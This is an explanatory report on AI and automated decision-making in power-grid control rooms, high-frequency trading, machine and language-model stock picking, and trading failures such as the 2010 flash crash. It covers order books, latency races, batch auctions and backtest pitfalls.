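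TenneT later tested the tool with all eight of the senior operators who use it. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) reports that every operator could complete the set tasks, four of them without help, and that the group's trust in such tools was moderate, at 69 out of 100. The test had no control group and included no bad advice, so it shows that the tool is easy to use but not that it improves decisions. A convincing trial would compare operators with their usual tools, operators with an agent, and the agent alone on the same difficult days. The European research project AI4REALNET has written test protocols that measure operators' workload and trust, according to CORDIS, the EU's research database.

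### What control rooms use

The programs in daily use mostly forecast, search for information or give advice. NESO found that 13 transmission operators in Europe, Asia and the United States had topology tools partly developed and operational, but only a few were starting to use machine learning for this.

Switzerland's transmission operator, Swissgrid, uses an AI tool that predicts how much extra energy the grid will need to stay in balance, chooses the cheapest offers and activates them without waiting for approval (Swissgrid, 2026). The tool went into service between January and May 2025. Operators still check the results regularly, an arrangement known as human on the loop. Swissgrid says its staff already had the necessary data but often lacked time to analyse it, so the tool's advantage is at least partly speed. Swissgrid gives no figures for the savings.

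California's grid operator uses a group of AI agents to help manage outages, according to *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* by OATI, a software vendor. In China, a State Grid company tested an assistant called Qihang with dispatchers in Pinghu. China Daily (2025) quotes a dispatcher at the company as saying that it cut the time spent finding information by 30% and made critical operations more than 40% more efficient. The second figure is hard to interpret without knowing how the company measured efficiency. Dialogue Earth relays a Chinese newspaper's claim that AI can bring the error in real-time consumption estimates below 3% for virtual power plants, which coordinate many small generators, batteries and flexible customers.

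Chinese companies and newspapers have also reported automatic restoration of power within three seconds of a fault, and later within 0.1 seconds. The basic method follows fixed rules and does not need AI. Sensors along a local line detect the surge of current that flows towards a fault. The fault must lie between the last sensor that detected the surge and the first that did not, so a controller opens the switches on either side of that section. It then closes another switch to supply the healthy sections from a neighbouring line. Customers on the damaged section have to wait for a repair crew. A learned forecast could help to check that the neighbouring line can carry the extra load.

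### Why utilities hold back

The time operators need to check a recommendation limits the learned programs more than the programs' speed does. Fuxjäger and colleagues produced recommendations in under three seconds, and operators usually have at least a few minutes to act. But TenneT found that a new set of plans every day would overload its operators, who have to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before they can use it. The first version in service therefore offered a fixed shortlist, which TenneT updates about once a month after going through new plans with the operators. This gives up some of the benefit of searching so many layouts.

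Swissgrid's operators, who had been balancing the grid for decades, asked why a machine should suddenly do it better. An earlier version of the tool only gave advice, and they hardly used it, partly because it took too much time. Swissgrid brought interns into the control room to increase use of the tool until the automatic version was ready.

Utilities also need a record of the reasons for each decision. After a blackout, investigators reconstruct what each operator knew and did, minute by minute. A log can show what a neural network recommended and what the simulator predicted, but the network's weights don't provide a reason that investigators could check. OATI reports that the deployments discussed by its panel of grid organisations shared several requirements, including that staff can trace and explain every answer and that the operator has the final say.

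That final say is most useful when the operator has time to think. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, watched TenneT's operators at work and found that as an event approaches, forecasts become more certain but there is less time to act on them. Operators can examine a plan properly a day ahead, but the weather may make it useless. By the time the event is a few minutes away, they know what the problem is but may have to accept the program's solution without checking it.

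## Trading at speeds no person can match

On a stock exchange, a price can go out of date in less than a thousandth of a second, so trading firms let programs place orders without human approval, whereas grid operators usually have minutes to consider a program's advice. Algorithmic trading is any trading in which a program decides the timing, price or size of orders. High-frequency trading is algorithmic trading that depends on very low latency (the delay between an event and the response) and holds positions only briefly. Most of the decisions behind the fastest trades are easy, and a person could make them too if given enough time.

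### The order book

For each stock, an exchange keeps an order book, which lists the offers to buy and sell it. Most are limit orders, which state a quantity and the worst price the trader will accept.

| Side | Price | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | $50.02 | 3,000 |
| Sell | $50.01 | 1,000 |
| Buy | $50.00 | 800 |
| Buy | $49.99 | 2,500 |

If someone orders 1,500 shares at up to $50.02, the exchange fills the order with 1,000 shares at $50.01 and 500 at $50.02. An order to buy at $50.00 can't trade yet, so it waits behind the orders for 800 shares already at that price. Orders with the best price trade first, and orders at the same price trade in the order they arrived.

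The spread is the gap between the best buying and selling prices, here one cent. Somebody who buys at $50.01 and immediately sells at $50.00 loses a cent a share, so the spread is a cost of trading. A market is liquid if people can trade large amounts quickly at little cost.

Exchanges used much the same rules when people traded face to face, but nobody could tell which of two shouts came a microsecond (a millionth of a second) earlier. Computers can detect that difference between two orders, and they give the whole trade to the earlier one.

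### From a price change to a trade

Suppose a futures contract on European shares rises, and a firm's program responds by buying a share that usually follows it. The exchange sends out the new price in a message. The program decodes the message, updates its own copy of the order book, decides whether to trade and builds an order. Before the order leaves, the firm's system should check that it is not too large, too far from the market price or beyond the firm's limits. Maciejewski (2026) timed parts of this process in *Packets, Transactions and Queues*, using more than a year of data from CME, the Chicago derivatives exchange.

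The order then reaches one of the exchange's gateways, which runs further risk checks. A sequencer puts the orders from all gateways into a single queue, and the matching engine takes each order in turn and either trades it or adds it to the book. Deutsche Börse's *Insights into Trading System Dynamics* (2025) gives times for Eurex, its derivatives exchange in Frankfurt.

| Step | Typical time in microseconds | Exchange |
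|---|---|---|
| Exchange sends price messages during a burst | One every 7.5 | CME |
| Program decodes a message and updates its order book | 1 in a fast design, 7 in a slower one | CME |
| Program completes all its steps, including the decision and the order | A few to a few tens | CME |
| Order travels to the exchange from a computer in the same building | 2 | Eurex |
| Order passes through the gateway to the matching engine | 12 | Eurex |
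| Exchange processes an order, from arrival to reply | 150 | London, 2015 |

The figures come from different systems and years, so they can't be added together to give the total time for one order. A person takes about a fifth of a second, or 200,000 microseconds, to react. The London exchange could have processed more than a thousand orders in that time, one after another.

The fastest firms react much faster than the table suggests, because they make trading decisions on specialised chips instead of in ordinary software. On Eurex's busiest products, about ten firms get an order back to the exchange within 2.83 microseconds of a price message. Eurex's own equipment accounts for at least 2.787 microseconds of that. The firms' equipment therefore adds less than 0.043 microseconds, about the time light takes to travel 13 metres.

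Forty-three nanoseconds is too short to read the whole message, because the price and quantity can arrive up to 100 nanoseconds after its first bit. Eurex's chief operating officer explains in Global Trading's *The need for speed* that some firms start sending an order before they have fully processed the incoming data. If the rest of the message shows that they guessed wrong, they can change the order's destination while still sending it. These orders had been putting a heavy load on the trading system, so in 2020 Eurex set up a special address where its network discards them.

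Trading at these speeds also leaves no time to run a large neural network. A learned model may have selected in advance which signals to respond to, but the response itself has to follow something close to a fixed rule.

### Quoting, splitting and racing

Market makers offer to buy and sell the same share and try to earn the spread between the two prices. If a market maker buys 1,000 shares at $50.00 and sells them at $50.01 before the price changes, it earns $10. High-frequency firms had taken over this work on most trading venues by the late 2000s, according to the survey *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026). Their programs need speed mainly to withdraw outdated quotes.

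Other programs split up large orders. A pension fund that tried to buy 500,000 shares at once would use up the cheapest offers and alert other traders, so its program sends small orders over hours or days. Speed matters less here, except when a program sends parts of an order to several exchanges. The parts arrive at slightly different times, and a faster trader who sees the first purchase can buy up the shares on the other exchanges. To counter this, the Royal Bank of Canada developed an order router, THOR, which delays the orders with the shortest journeys so that they all arrive together.

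The third job is racing to trade at out-of-date prices. In the order book above, a market maker offers 1,000 shares at $50.01. Suppose buyers on another exchange will now pay $50.02. The first program to arrive buys the 1,000 shares for $50,010 and resells them for $50,020, a gain of $10. A program that arrives a microsecond later gets nothing. The market maker is racing too, to cancel its offer before another program can buy the shares.

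Economists call this latency arbitrage. Everyone in the race sees the same public price, and nobody needs a better estimate of what the company is worth. The market maker has lost $10. It earns half a cent a share, so it must trade 2,000 shares with ordinary customers to recover the loss. It therefore quotes slightly worse prices to everyone.

*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* compares the firms' spending on speed to a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two equally fast firms share 1,000 such races a day and earn $5,000 each. Faster equipment costs $2,000 a day. If only one firm buys it, that firm wins every race and keeps $8,000 while the other earns nothing. Both therefore buy it, and they still split the races evenly, but each now keeps only $3,000.

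### Races on the London Stock Exchange

Ordinary market data can't show these races, because an order that arrives too late leaves no trace in the order book. In *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) instead used the London Stock Exchange's complete message records, which include failed orders and failed cancellations. The UK's financial regulator, where two of them worked, used its legal powers to obtain the data. The records cover about 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days in autumn 2015, for shares in the 350 largest UK-listed companies. The exchange recorded the time each message reached the outer edge of its network, which is effectively where the race ends.

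Aquilina and colleagues counted a race when at least two participants went for the same share at the same price, with at least one succeeding and at least one failing. The first two attempts also had to arrive too close together for the second to be a reaction to the first, within a window that was usually about 200 microseconds and never more than 500.

A typical share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. With random arrivals, two messages would have reached the same side of the book within 500 microseconds of each other fewer than four times a day. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds, and the average was 79. A human reaction takes at least 20,000 times as long as the most common margin. In about 4% of races, the message that arrived first lost because it went through a slightly slower gateway.

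All the races in one FTSE 100 share took up a total of 0.043 seconds of the trading day but accounted for 22% of the share's trading volume. The average race was worth only about £2, less than in the worked example. In about one race in five, the winner showed a loss a second later. Six firms won 82% of the races.

To estimate the cost of races, Aquilina and colleagues divided total race profits by the value of all trading and got 0.42 basis points (hundredths of a percent), or 42 pence on a £10,000 trade. Market makers' losses to racers equalled about 0.53 basis points of the value of trading outside races. Investors paid market makers a little over 3 basis points on that trading. Without races, the cost of trading would fall by about 17% if market makers passed on the whole saving.

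Both results depend heavily on how close together two messages must be to count as a race. The saving ranges from 7% to 42%, depending on the definition. Aquilina and colleagues also extrapolated their results to the world's stock markets, estimating race profits of $4.8 billion for 2018, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. That estimate is much less certain than the London figures because it assumes that other exchanges work like London's. It also leaves out futures, bonds and currencies, where firms race as well.

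### How much trading programs do

WatersTechnology's *Four years of academic study on HFT yields complicated results* puts high-frequency trading at just over half of US share volume and at 24% to 43% in Europe. The European range dates from May 2013 and comes from a European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) study of 100 stocks in nine countries, according to CMS's *ESMA* (2014).

The range is wide because ESMA counted in two ways. According to WatersTechnology's *HFT May Account for Three Quarters of European Equity Orders*, the lower figure includes only firms that specialise in high-frequency trading, which excludes investment banks that also do it. The higher figure classifies firms by how they trade each stock. The shares are much larger when measured by orders, at 58% and 76%, because fast firms constantly cancel and replace their orders. High-frequency trading is only one kind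 of algorithmic trading, so programs as a whole must have accounted for larger shares than these.

Newer statistics tend to measure electronic trading or message volume. *US Treasury electronic trading hits two-year high as volumes surge* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that 61% of trading in US government bonds was electronic in October 2026, but an electronic trade may still begin with a person clicking a button. Basar (2026), in *U.S. Exchanges Handle Record Volumes*, reports that the New York Stock Exchange has processed more than a trillion messages in a day three times. Even spread over 24 hours, that is over 11 million a second, which only programs could send, but the total doesn't show who made the trades.

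### Does speed help investors?

Automation has made trading cheaper. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* cites research showing that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads and made quoted prices more informative. Aquilina and colleagues agree that the change from people to computers brought clear improvements, but add that most of the fall in trading costs seems to have come by the mid-2000s, before firms competed over microseconds. The early gains are therefore a much better argument for using programs than for making them ever faster.

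The London data give only limited support to one defence of the race, that a fast market maker offers better prices because it can withdraw them before somebody exploits them. In about 10% of races the offer was cancelled in time, and in the other 90% somebody took the old price. The six fastest firms did about 80% of the taking but had posted only 42% of the offers that racers took. Two of the six did a good deal of both, while the other four took five times as much as they provided. Outside races, though, these firms also posted offers that ordinary investors used, so their effect on the market was not purely harmful.

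Investors with slower data are at a disadvantage too. In the United States, many rely on a consolidated feed that combines prices from all the exchanges. *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026) cites a measurement from 2015–16 in which this feed delivered quotes about 1,128 microseconds after the exchange issued them, compared with tens of microseconds for the direct feeds that exchanges sell. The consolidated feed has since become faster. The paper also cites a study of dark pools, private venues that often copy their prices from a public exchange. High-frequency traders were on the winning side of 96% to 99% of the trades made there at out-of-date prices.

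Aquilina and colleagues acknowledge that 42 pence on £10,000 hardly matters to a household saving for retirement. The waste is easier to see in the tiny time advantages that firms now fight over. Mosaic Finance, a French trading firm, has accused rivals of exploiting a technique on Eurex that saves 3.2 nanoseconds, in which light travels about a metre, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *High-Speed Traders Are Feuding Over a Way To Save 3.2 Billionths*. Eurex calls the claims baseless. A lead that small can still decide a race, because Deutsche Börse found that messages more than 3 nanoseconds apart always stayed in order in the switch it tested. Global Trading's *Eurex’s frames-to-packet switch amounts to a CST ban, sources say* reports that traders think a change to Eurex's monitoring in April 2026 ends the technique.

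Liquidity may vanish when investors need it most, which is a more serious worry than the average cost. Spreads measured on quiet days don't capture this risk. Many fast firms have no duty to keep quoting. When prices jump, the risk of selling at an old price rises, so a well-designed program widens its quotes or withdraws them, as many did in the US flash crash of May 2010.

### Batch auctions and speed bumps

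In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), Cramton, Budish and Shim blame the arms race on the design of exchanges rather than on the trading firms. They propose frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then executes them all at a single price.

In the earlier race for 1,000 shares, if the price moves halfway through the interval, the market maker has 50,000 microseconds to cancel its offer, which is plenty for a program. If it doesn't cancel, several programs bid for the same shares in the same auction. A bid of $50.02 beats a bid of $50.01, so competition pushes the price up to the new value and the $10 gain disappears. Being 10 microseconds faster helps only if the news arrives in the last 10 microseconds of the interval, which happens one time in 10,000. In a letter to the US derivatives regulator, Budish, Cramton and Shim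 also predicted that market makers would offer more shares at each price, which should make small flash crashes less likely.

People would still be too slow to take part directly, since a tenth of a second is half a human reaction time. A program that trades on several exchanges would also have to wait for the auction while prices elsewhere kept moving. The 17% saving is a prediction from a model, not a result from an exchange that switched. Some traders seem to want batch auctions. Finance Magnates' *ESMA Reviews EU Equity Trading Shifts as Liquidity Remains Stable* reports that continuous trading on public order books in Europe declined between 2022 and 2025, while batch auctions, closing auctions and direct trading with banks and other dealers grew. The growth in batch auctions shows that they are practical, but not that they are cheaper for investors.

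Speed bumps are a smaller change. The US exchange IEX sends incoming orders through a long coil of optical fibre, which delays them by 350 microseconds. The delay works because the exchange can update the prices of certain orders while the incoming ones are still in the fibre. Delaying every order equally would not be enough, because the orders would still arrive in the same sequence.

Other exchanges delay only the orders that would take an existing offer, which gives market makers time to cancel their offers. The risk is that market makers can advertise good prices and withdraw them as soon as they see a large order trading elsewhere. The Canadian exchange TSX Alpha introduced such a delay, of a few milliseconds, in 2015. One team of academic economists concluded that it made trading more expensive across the Canadian market, but a Bank of Canada working paper found no effect on market-wide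 costs. TSX Alpha changed its fees at the same time, which makes the effect of the delay hard to isolate.

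## Choosing investments: do machines beat analysts and fund managers?

The first program to reach an out-of-date price wins a latency race. An investor who plans to hold a share for a year gains little from speed and needs to estimate the company's future worth better than other people do. Machines have beaten stock analysts by a small margin, and one did far better than most fund managers in a simulation of past markets. But no published test seems to show a machine choosing investments reliably better than the best professionals in live trading.

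### Why the question is hard to settle

Much of a fund's return comes from the market as a whole, so investors separate that part from the rest. Beta measures how strongly a fund moves with the market, and alpha is the return that beta does not explain. If the market returns 10% more than cash, a fund with a beta of 0.5 should return about 5% more than cash. If the fund returns 7% more than cash instead, its alpha is 2%.

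Alpha is very noisy. Suppose a manager's skill adds 2 percentage points a year, while luck typically adds or subtracts about 6. Over n years, the effect of luck on the average shrinks to 6/√n, so it takes 36 years for the effect of skill to be twice that of luck, a common threshold for ruling out chance.

A strategy that works also attracts rivals, whose buying pushes prices up sooner and removes the profit. Trading costs reduce returns too. A fund that replaces half its portfolio every quarter turns over the whole portfolio twice a year. If each sale and each purchase costs 0.5%, the fund has to gain 2% a year to break even.

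The profit available from picking shares well may be small. *The Value of Information* (Kadan and Manela, 2026) estimates that what informed traders know about US shares is worth 0.04% of the market's value, while investors pay 0.67% in fees in search of better returns. But the estimate covers only what traders actually gained, and a machine might find information they missed.

The best-known candidate for superhuman investing is the Medallion fund of Renaissance Technologies, a firm founded by the mathematician Jim Simons. According to Gregory Zuckerman's book *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), the fund returned an average of 66% a year before fees and 39% after them between 1988 and 2018. Luck is not a plausible explanation for returns that high over three decades. Zuckerman also quotes a former chief executive, Robert Mercer, as saying that the fund was right on about 50.75% of its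 trades. If trades are independent and each wins or loses the same amount, 10,000 of them would produce 150 more wins than losses, give or take about 100 through luck. A million trades would produce 15,000 more wins than losses, give or take only about 1,000. An investor who makes 50 decisions a year could never detect such a small advantage.

Renaissance keeps its methods secret, so outsiders can't tell how much of Medallion's profit comes from learned models and how much from better data, low trading costs or borrowed money. Medallion holds most positions briefly, so its record provides little evidence about whether a machine can judge a company's long-term value. The fund closed to outside investors long ago. The funds Renaissance offers them hold shares for longer and have done much worse. In 2020 Medallion gained about 76%, while the largest of those funds lost roughly a fifth.

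### A machine analyst

Stock analysts are easier to test than secretive funds because they publish their forecasts. For *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine* (2022), Cao, Jiang and colleagues collected 948,054 forecasts of share prices a year ahead, made by 11,341 analysts covering 6,190 companies. They trained several kinds of machine-learning model on company accounts, industry and economic data and the text of company disclosures, then combined the models' predictions. They did not give the models any analysts' forecasts.

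Cao and colleagues' model came closer to the actual price than the analyst did in 54.5% of cases between 2001 and 2018, according to Maryland Smith Research's *Why Man + Machine Adds Up to Better Stock Picks* (2024), which gives the figures from the published version. That is a narrow win over analysts as a group, and far from superhuman. Cao and colleagues also write that they kept improving the model until they were confident it would beat the analysts, so the kinds of cases in which it won are more informative than its overall win.

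The machine did best when a company had published a lot of information. Analysts did better with small companies, companies in financial distress, and companies whose value lay more in research or staff than in buildings and equipment. Some of these cases depend on industry knowledge that is hard to get from documents, and a distressed company may have few precedents in the data.

Analysts may also publish forecasts they don't quite believe, for instance to please the companies they cover. The researchers used machine learning to estimate and remove such biases. The corrected forecasts beat the machine 46.5% of the time, up from 45.5%, which closes only about a fifth of the gap to 50%. The 2022 draft had attributed 69% of the gap to bias, so the share attributed to bias is sensitive to how the researchers built their models.

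Adding the analysts' forecasts to the machine's inputs improved its performance again. The combined model avoided about 90% of the analysts' extreme errors and 40% of the original machine's. This shows that analysts had information the machine lacked, but not that an analyst who consults a machine would do as well as a machine that uses analysts' forecasts. The draft has some evidence on that question too. After new kinds of data became available, such as satellite images of shops' car parks, analysts improved relative to the machine, mainly at brokerages that had hired AI staff.

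### Adjusting fund managers' portfolios

In *An AI Analyst Made 30 Years of Stock Picks*, Walsh (2025) describes how researchers at Stanford and Boston College compared an AI model with fund managers. They trained the model on market data from 1980 to 1990, using 170 variables from public sources, then gave it the holdings of about 3,300 US share funds between 1990 and 2020. Each quarter the model sorted shares into ten groups by expected performance and swapped weak holdings for similar shares with better prospects. It changed about half of each portfolio while preserving features such as the level of risk. At the end of each quarter, the researchers reset each portfolio to the manager's actual holdings.

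The managers had earned an average alpha of $2.8 million a quarter. The model's changes added $17.1 million, and the model beat 93% of the managers. Ed deHaan, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2025) that the team at first thought the result could not be real. They spent a year looking for a mistake and did not find one.

The simulation gave one fund at a time a tool that none of its rivals had. Suzie Noh, another of the researchers, says that much of the advantage would disappear if every investor used it. The model relied mostly on simple facts, such as a company's size and the trading volume of its stock. DeHaan thinks an investment firm could have done the same work before AI by hiring enough specialists. That was expensive, so firms did not do it, and part of the machine's advantage was that it could do a large amount of ordinary analysis cheaply.

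QOSHE's *Harvard study shows AI stock trading rivals many picks* (2026) reports on a working paper in which AI predicted the direction of 71% of fund managers' trades. This is evidence that part of the job is routine, but it doesn't show that a machine does it better, because a program that copies a manager's trades would copy the bad ones too.

### How a backtest can look superhuman

The Stanford result is a backtest, which applies a strategy to past prices to see what it would have earned. Backtests take little effort to run, so researchers can run many and report the best. If someone tests 1,000 worthless strategies and accepts any result so good that chance alone would produce it only 2.5% of the time, about 25 will pass.

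The best-performing trading programs can look highly skilled by chance. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) found that the alpha of a typical program, measured over about a year of returns, has a standard error of 7.2% a year. With that much noise, the best of 1,000 independent worthless strategies would appear to earn an alpha of about 23%.

The problem remains even if some of the strategies work. If 10 of the 1,000 work and each of those has an even chance of passing, about 5 good strategies pass along with 25 worthless ones. A second test on fresh data is the best remedy, because on average fewer than one of the 25 would pass again. Without fresh data, researchers can divide the 2.5% threshold by the number of strategies they tried, but this works only if they disclose every one. With 1,000 attempts, a result then has to be about four standard errors above zero instead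 of two.

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can also have memorized what happened in the period it is tested on. Wang asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. It gave the right direction 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. A backtest on 2022 would partly measure that memory. Hiding companies' names and dates makes recall harder but may not prevent it.

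Researchers' choices also introduce hindsight. The Stanford model learned from old data, but researchers chose its 170 variables decades later, when they could know which kinds of data had proved useful. Wang's own test used 56 companies that are large today. Equal holdings of all 56 would have gained 40.1% in 2020, compared with 17.2% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies, because the list leaves out companies that have since shrunk.

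A backtest can mislead if it ignores the time of day that news came out. Wang tested a simple rule that bought shares after good earnings news and bet against them after bad news. The rule earned 0.32% a trade when the backtest matched headlines to prices by date alone. But many of those headlines had come out after the market closed, so the backtest included trades based on news that had not yet been published. With the correct times and trades at the next opening, the rule lost 0.07% a trade.

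### Language models as investors

Language models have forecast company earnings slightly less accurately than the typical analyst. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, gave 13 models material from 45,964 quarterly reports filed between 2001 and 2024. With all the available information, the models' direct forecasts of the next quarter's earnings ranked on average at the 43.4th percentile of analysts. If the models' memory of those years affected the forecasts, it would have improved them, so their true ability may be lower.

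Live contests rule out such memories because the outcomes do not exist yet when the models trade. In Alpha Arena, which ran for 17 days in October and November 2025, six models each traded cryptocurrency derivatives with $10,000 of real money and no human input. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists final balances from $12,231 for Alibaba's Qwen3 Max down to $4,126 for GPT-5, a loss of about 59%. Together the six lost about 30% of their money. Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* puts GPT-5's loss at more than 62%.

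Jiang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models*, ran a seven-week contest in US shares with simulated money. DeepSeek-V3 gained 14.2%, more than the funds run by two well-known investors, Bill Miller (about 10%) and Cathie Wood (about 8%). An S&P 500 fund gained about 4.3%, and GPT-5 lost 1.0%. Jiang and colleagues credit the investors' gains to independent reasoning, but two famous funds over seven weeks are weak evidence for any conclusion.

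Other early tests had conflicting results. *When Agents Trade* (2025) reports that agents often did better than buying and holding, whereas *StockBench* (2025) found that most models struggled to do so. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) found in 50-day experiments that success in one market did not carry over to others, as one would expect if much of that success was luck.

Wang's study is more informative because it ran the test 91 times, across six small and mid-sized models and three trading periods. The table gives each model's average return in the runs with names and dates hidden.

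| | January–November 2026 | 2022 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model | +8.1% | +1.4% | +25.4% |
| Worst model | −0.6% | −8.4% | +0.9% |
| Fixed trend-following rule | +19.0% | −5.9% | +67.4% |
| S&P 500 fund | +12.1% | −18.6% | +17.2% |

The models did well in 2022 mainly because they held a lot of cash. The best of them had a beta of 0.01, so it was hardly exposed to the market. Holding cash also cost them money in 2020. On average they had 69% of their money in shares at the February peak, 14% at the bottom in March and only 42% at the end of June, when prices had mostly recovered.

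None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. Wang also replaced each share that a model traded with a random one from the same industry on the same day. On average, the models' decisions ranked at the 54th percentile of these random choices, compared with the 50th expected from no skill. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random starting number ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, which is a good reason to distrust any contest in which each model trades only once.

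Larger models have not done much better. In *Quant-Arena* (Qian, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), nine leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, wrote programs to choose Chinese shares. Each could test up to five versions on data from 2022 and 2023 before the researchers ran the final one on data from 2024. Of 38 combinations of model and reasoning setting, 13 made money and one, GPT-6 Sol on its medium setting, beat the market, returning 18.4% against 17.1%. On its other four settings, GPT-6 Sol returned between −2.5% and 8.6%, so the win could easily be luck. Practice on the earlier years raised the models' scores for those years by 10.4 points on average but their scores for 2024 by only 5.7, which suggests that part of what they learned was noise.

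Jia, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Trading Loop*, report a better result. Their simulated account gained 34.5% between March and August 2026, while an S&P 500 fund gained 14.4%, but the account also had a larger fall during that period. It used rule-based fallbacks and favoured shares that had recently risen, so it is hard to tell how much the language models contributed.

Most of these studies compare models with the market rather than with professionals. Most fund managers also fail to beat the market after fees, so a model that trails an index fund is not necessarily worse than a typical manager, but investors have no reason to pay for its choices.

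### What trading firms let agents do

Autonomous agents have the most freedom in cryptocurrency trading. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes a system in which 3,505 agents traded real cryptocurrency for 21 days, each with its own user-funded account. Neither these agents nor those of a successor system showed any ability to predict the direction of prices, and the successor's agents lost money overall. Even so, in Ang (2026), *Who's trading your crypto?*, the head of the analytics company Nansen predicts that trading through agents will be the norm by 2028.

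*AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, 2026) reports that nearly half of the investment firms in a survey use generative AI in their daily business but give it little autonomy. Aberdeen Investments has let trades go through without a trader since 2023, mainly small ones and those for index funds, according to The DESK's *Traders see AI everywhere, all at once* (2026). Its newer AI agents take over laborious tasks such as data analysis. In these cases, people still choose the investments, and the machine helps with the research or the trading.

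Wang's results support that division of work. When Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep 30% of the portfolio in cash in uncertain or falling markets, the model cut its shareholdings by about 30 percentage points. It followed the rule reliably but could not pick shares that beat the market.

Traders interviewed by Risk.net call agentic traders "a long way off", and St. Clair (2026) gives two reasons in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*: the risk that an agent goes rogue and the value of human relationships. An agent with access to a firm's money could run up large losses before anybody stops it, and the firm would still have to answer to its clients. Relationships matter most for large bond trades, which often go through dealers instead of an open order book. In The DESK's *Buy-side traders say AI’s promise is tempered by fiduciary responsibility* (2026), a trader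 at Invesco says dealers have always promised a better price to clients who show a large order to them alone. Part of a trader's job is to decide which dealers to trust with that information.

Traders have an interest in this answer, and some of their bosses are less sure of it. *AI could shrink trader roles*, also from Risk.net, quotes a markets executive who expects firms to ask whether they want ten traders, or eight AI agents with an AI engineer and a risk manager to supervise them. Managers at DekaBank and BNP Paribas's asset management arm think the change is most likely to start in hedging, managing risk positions and bond trading.

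## When trading programs fail together, and how markets stop them

Investment firms hesitate to give AI agents control of their money partly because an agent could lose a large sum before anyone stopped it. Much simpler programs have already caused such losses. In May 2010, US share prices fell sharply and recovered within about half an hour while a large selling program and many fast traders reacted to one another. In August 2012, a software fault at the broker Knight Capital cost it more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Because the two events had different causes, a safeguard that would have stopped one might have done little to stop the other.

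### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

US shares were already falling that day because of worries about Greek government debt. At 14:32 New York time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against further losses. The E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 and trades on CME. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

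The *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010), by staff of the US derivatives regulator (the CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructs what followed.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:32 | The fund's program starts selling |
| 14:41–14:44 | High-frequency firms, which had built up about 3,300 contracts, sell about 2,000 of them, and the E-mini falls 3% |
| 14:45:13–14:45:27 | These firms trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings |
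| 14:45:28 | CME's system pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 14:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon starts to recover |
| 14:40–15:00 | Some shares trade at absurd prices |
| About 15:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

The program's 9% rule was based on the assumption that high volume meant plenty of buyers. That afternoon, much of the volume came from fast firms passing the same contracts back and forth. The 27,000 contracts they traded in those 14 seconds hardly changed what they held, but under the 9% rule that volume alone required the fund to sell another 2,400 or so. More selling led to more trading among the fast firms, which led to more selling. The sale took about 20 minutes, while an earlier one of the same size had taken over five hours.

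By 14:45:28, there were buy orders for only about 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the morning's level. CME's system then paused trading for five seconds, as it does when it detects that stop orders are about to set off a chain of sales. A stop order sells automatically once the price falls to a chosen level, so each sale can push the price down to the next trader's stop. The pause gave buyers time to place new orders. It probably helped, because the recovery began so soon afterwards, but we can't tell from one event what would have happened without it.

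Individual shares had a separate crisis. Many trading firms' systems shut down automatically because such sharp price moves might have meant the data was wrong. Some market makers were required to keep a quote posted, and had offered to buy at a cent, a price they never expected anybody to accept. Once the realistic offers were gone, orders to sell at any price were matched with these, and shares in the consulting company Accenture briefly traded for a cent. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those a few minutes earlier.

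In a June 2010 survey, over 80% of US retail financial advisers blamed the day's volatility mainly on an overreliance on computers and high-frequency trading. *The Flash Crash*, a study that used CME's records of every E-mini trade, concludes that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash. They traded as they had on the previous three days, with small holdings and high volume. But their usual trading was still part of the loop, because it produced the volume to which the fund's program responded.

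The size of the fund's order doesn't explain the crash either. CME Group reported that 5.7 million E-mini contracts were traded that day, and the fund's 75,000 were about 1.3% of them. In 2015, US authorities also accused Navinder Sarao, a London trader, of contributing to the crash by placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, a practice known as spoofing. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in 2016. But he had switched off his main spoofing program by about 14:40, before the steepest part of the fall, so he was at most one of several causes.

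### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight began installing new code for this program on 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code used the same on-off setting that had once activated Power Peg.

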